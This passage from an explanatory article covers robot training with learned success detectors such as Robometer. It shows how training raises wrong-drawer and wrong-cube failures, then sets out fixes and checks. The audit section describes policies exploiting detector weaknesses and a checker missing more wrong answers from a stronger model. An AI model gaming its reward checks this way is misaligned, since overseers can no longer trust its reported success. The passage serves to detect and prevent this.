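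where R is the attempt's reward and a smaller β allows bigger changes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the rest. Suppose every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5. Successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened. A failure can therefore become more common even if successes score higher, as long as it scores better than the behaviour it replaces.

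This rule also worked for stacking, where the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would cause problems. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

The last row of the table shows their fix. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the scene again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then gets a low score. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, this fix stopped the robot from stacking the wrong cube and raised success from 19% to 82%. Training this way requires a simulator, but the resulting policy can run on a real robot.

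### Checks before training

Recall and the false-positive rate can be measured on separate sets of attempts, so a realistic test doesn't need thousands of successes. A person can stage successes in varied positions to test recall, and the robot can run its initial policy to test the false-positive rate. The formula above then gives the precision for any expected success rate. If nearly all of the robot's attempts fail, a person needs to check only the ones the detector marks as successes, which in the opening example means about 509 attempts instead of 10,000.

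The failure examples must include near misses. For a task like inserting a memory module, *PAKT* (2026) collected about 3,000 failure images and 1,500 success images, deliberately including half-finished insertions and contact with the wrong slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recorded extra examples of its classifier's likely mistakes for some tasks. Such sets are useful for training, but a third of the PAKT images show success, so precision measured on them would be far too optimistic for a robot that rarely succeeds.

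A stacking test should include separate results for the wrong cube on top, cubes side by side, a cube still in the gripper and a stack that is about to fall. Luo and colleagues propose comparing the average reward for each suspicious kind of failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The comparison took 120 to 512 attempts, against 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. However, it can only test kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

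The threshold should be based on failures as well as successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* set it so that about 90% of known successes would pass, and gave each reward only once. Together, these changes raised one agent's score in Minigrid from 12 to 31. However, a threshold chosen from successes alone controls recall but leaves the false-positive rate unknown. For higher precision, the designer can raise the threshold until the false-positive rate on realistic failures is low enough, then check the recall.

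Requiring several accepted frames in a row can remove brief errors. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only after the classifier's output has stayed above a high threshold for a set number of frames, or after a person confirms success. Requiring consecutive frames won't help if the classifier keeps accepting a cube that sits in the wrong place for the rest of the episode. If no threshold gives acceptable precision, a person can confirm each detection before the robot learns from it, which is feasible while detections are rare.

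### Audits during training

A detector that passes every test on the initial policy can still fail later, because the policy's behaviour changes. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger.

The most useful way to audit the detector is to watch a random sample of newly detected successes after each round of training. If all 30 in a sample are real, the share of false successes is probably below 10%. If several are false in the same way, the policy may be exploiting a weakness in the detector, even if its true success rate is still rising. The sample should come from the latest round, since older episodes can hide a recent change. Watching a few rejected attempts can also reveal successes that the detector systematically misses.

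In self-imitation, the designer can then remove the false successes from the stored data, add them to the detector's training set as failures, and choose a new threshold. The detector's own predictions should not be used as new examples of success, because training on a confident mistake would make the detector more likely to repeat it. EvoHIL prevents this by using only successes that a person has confirmed. It labels all other frames as provisional failures, so some real successes are mislabeled. It replaces the old classifier with an updated one only if the update passes a test on separate data. For a robot that rarely succeeds, that test should include the latest false positives and measure precision at the robot's current success rate.
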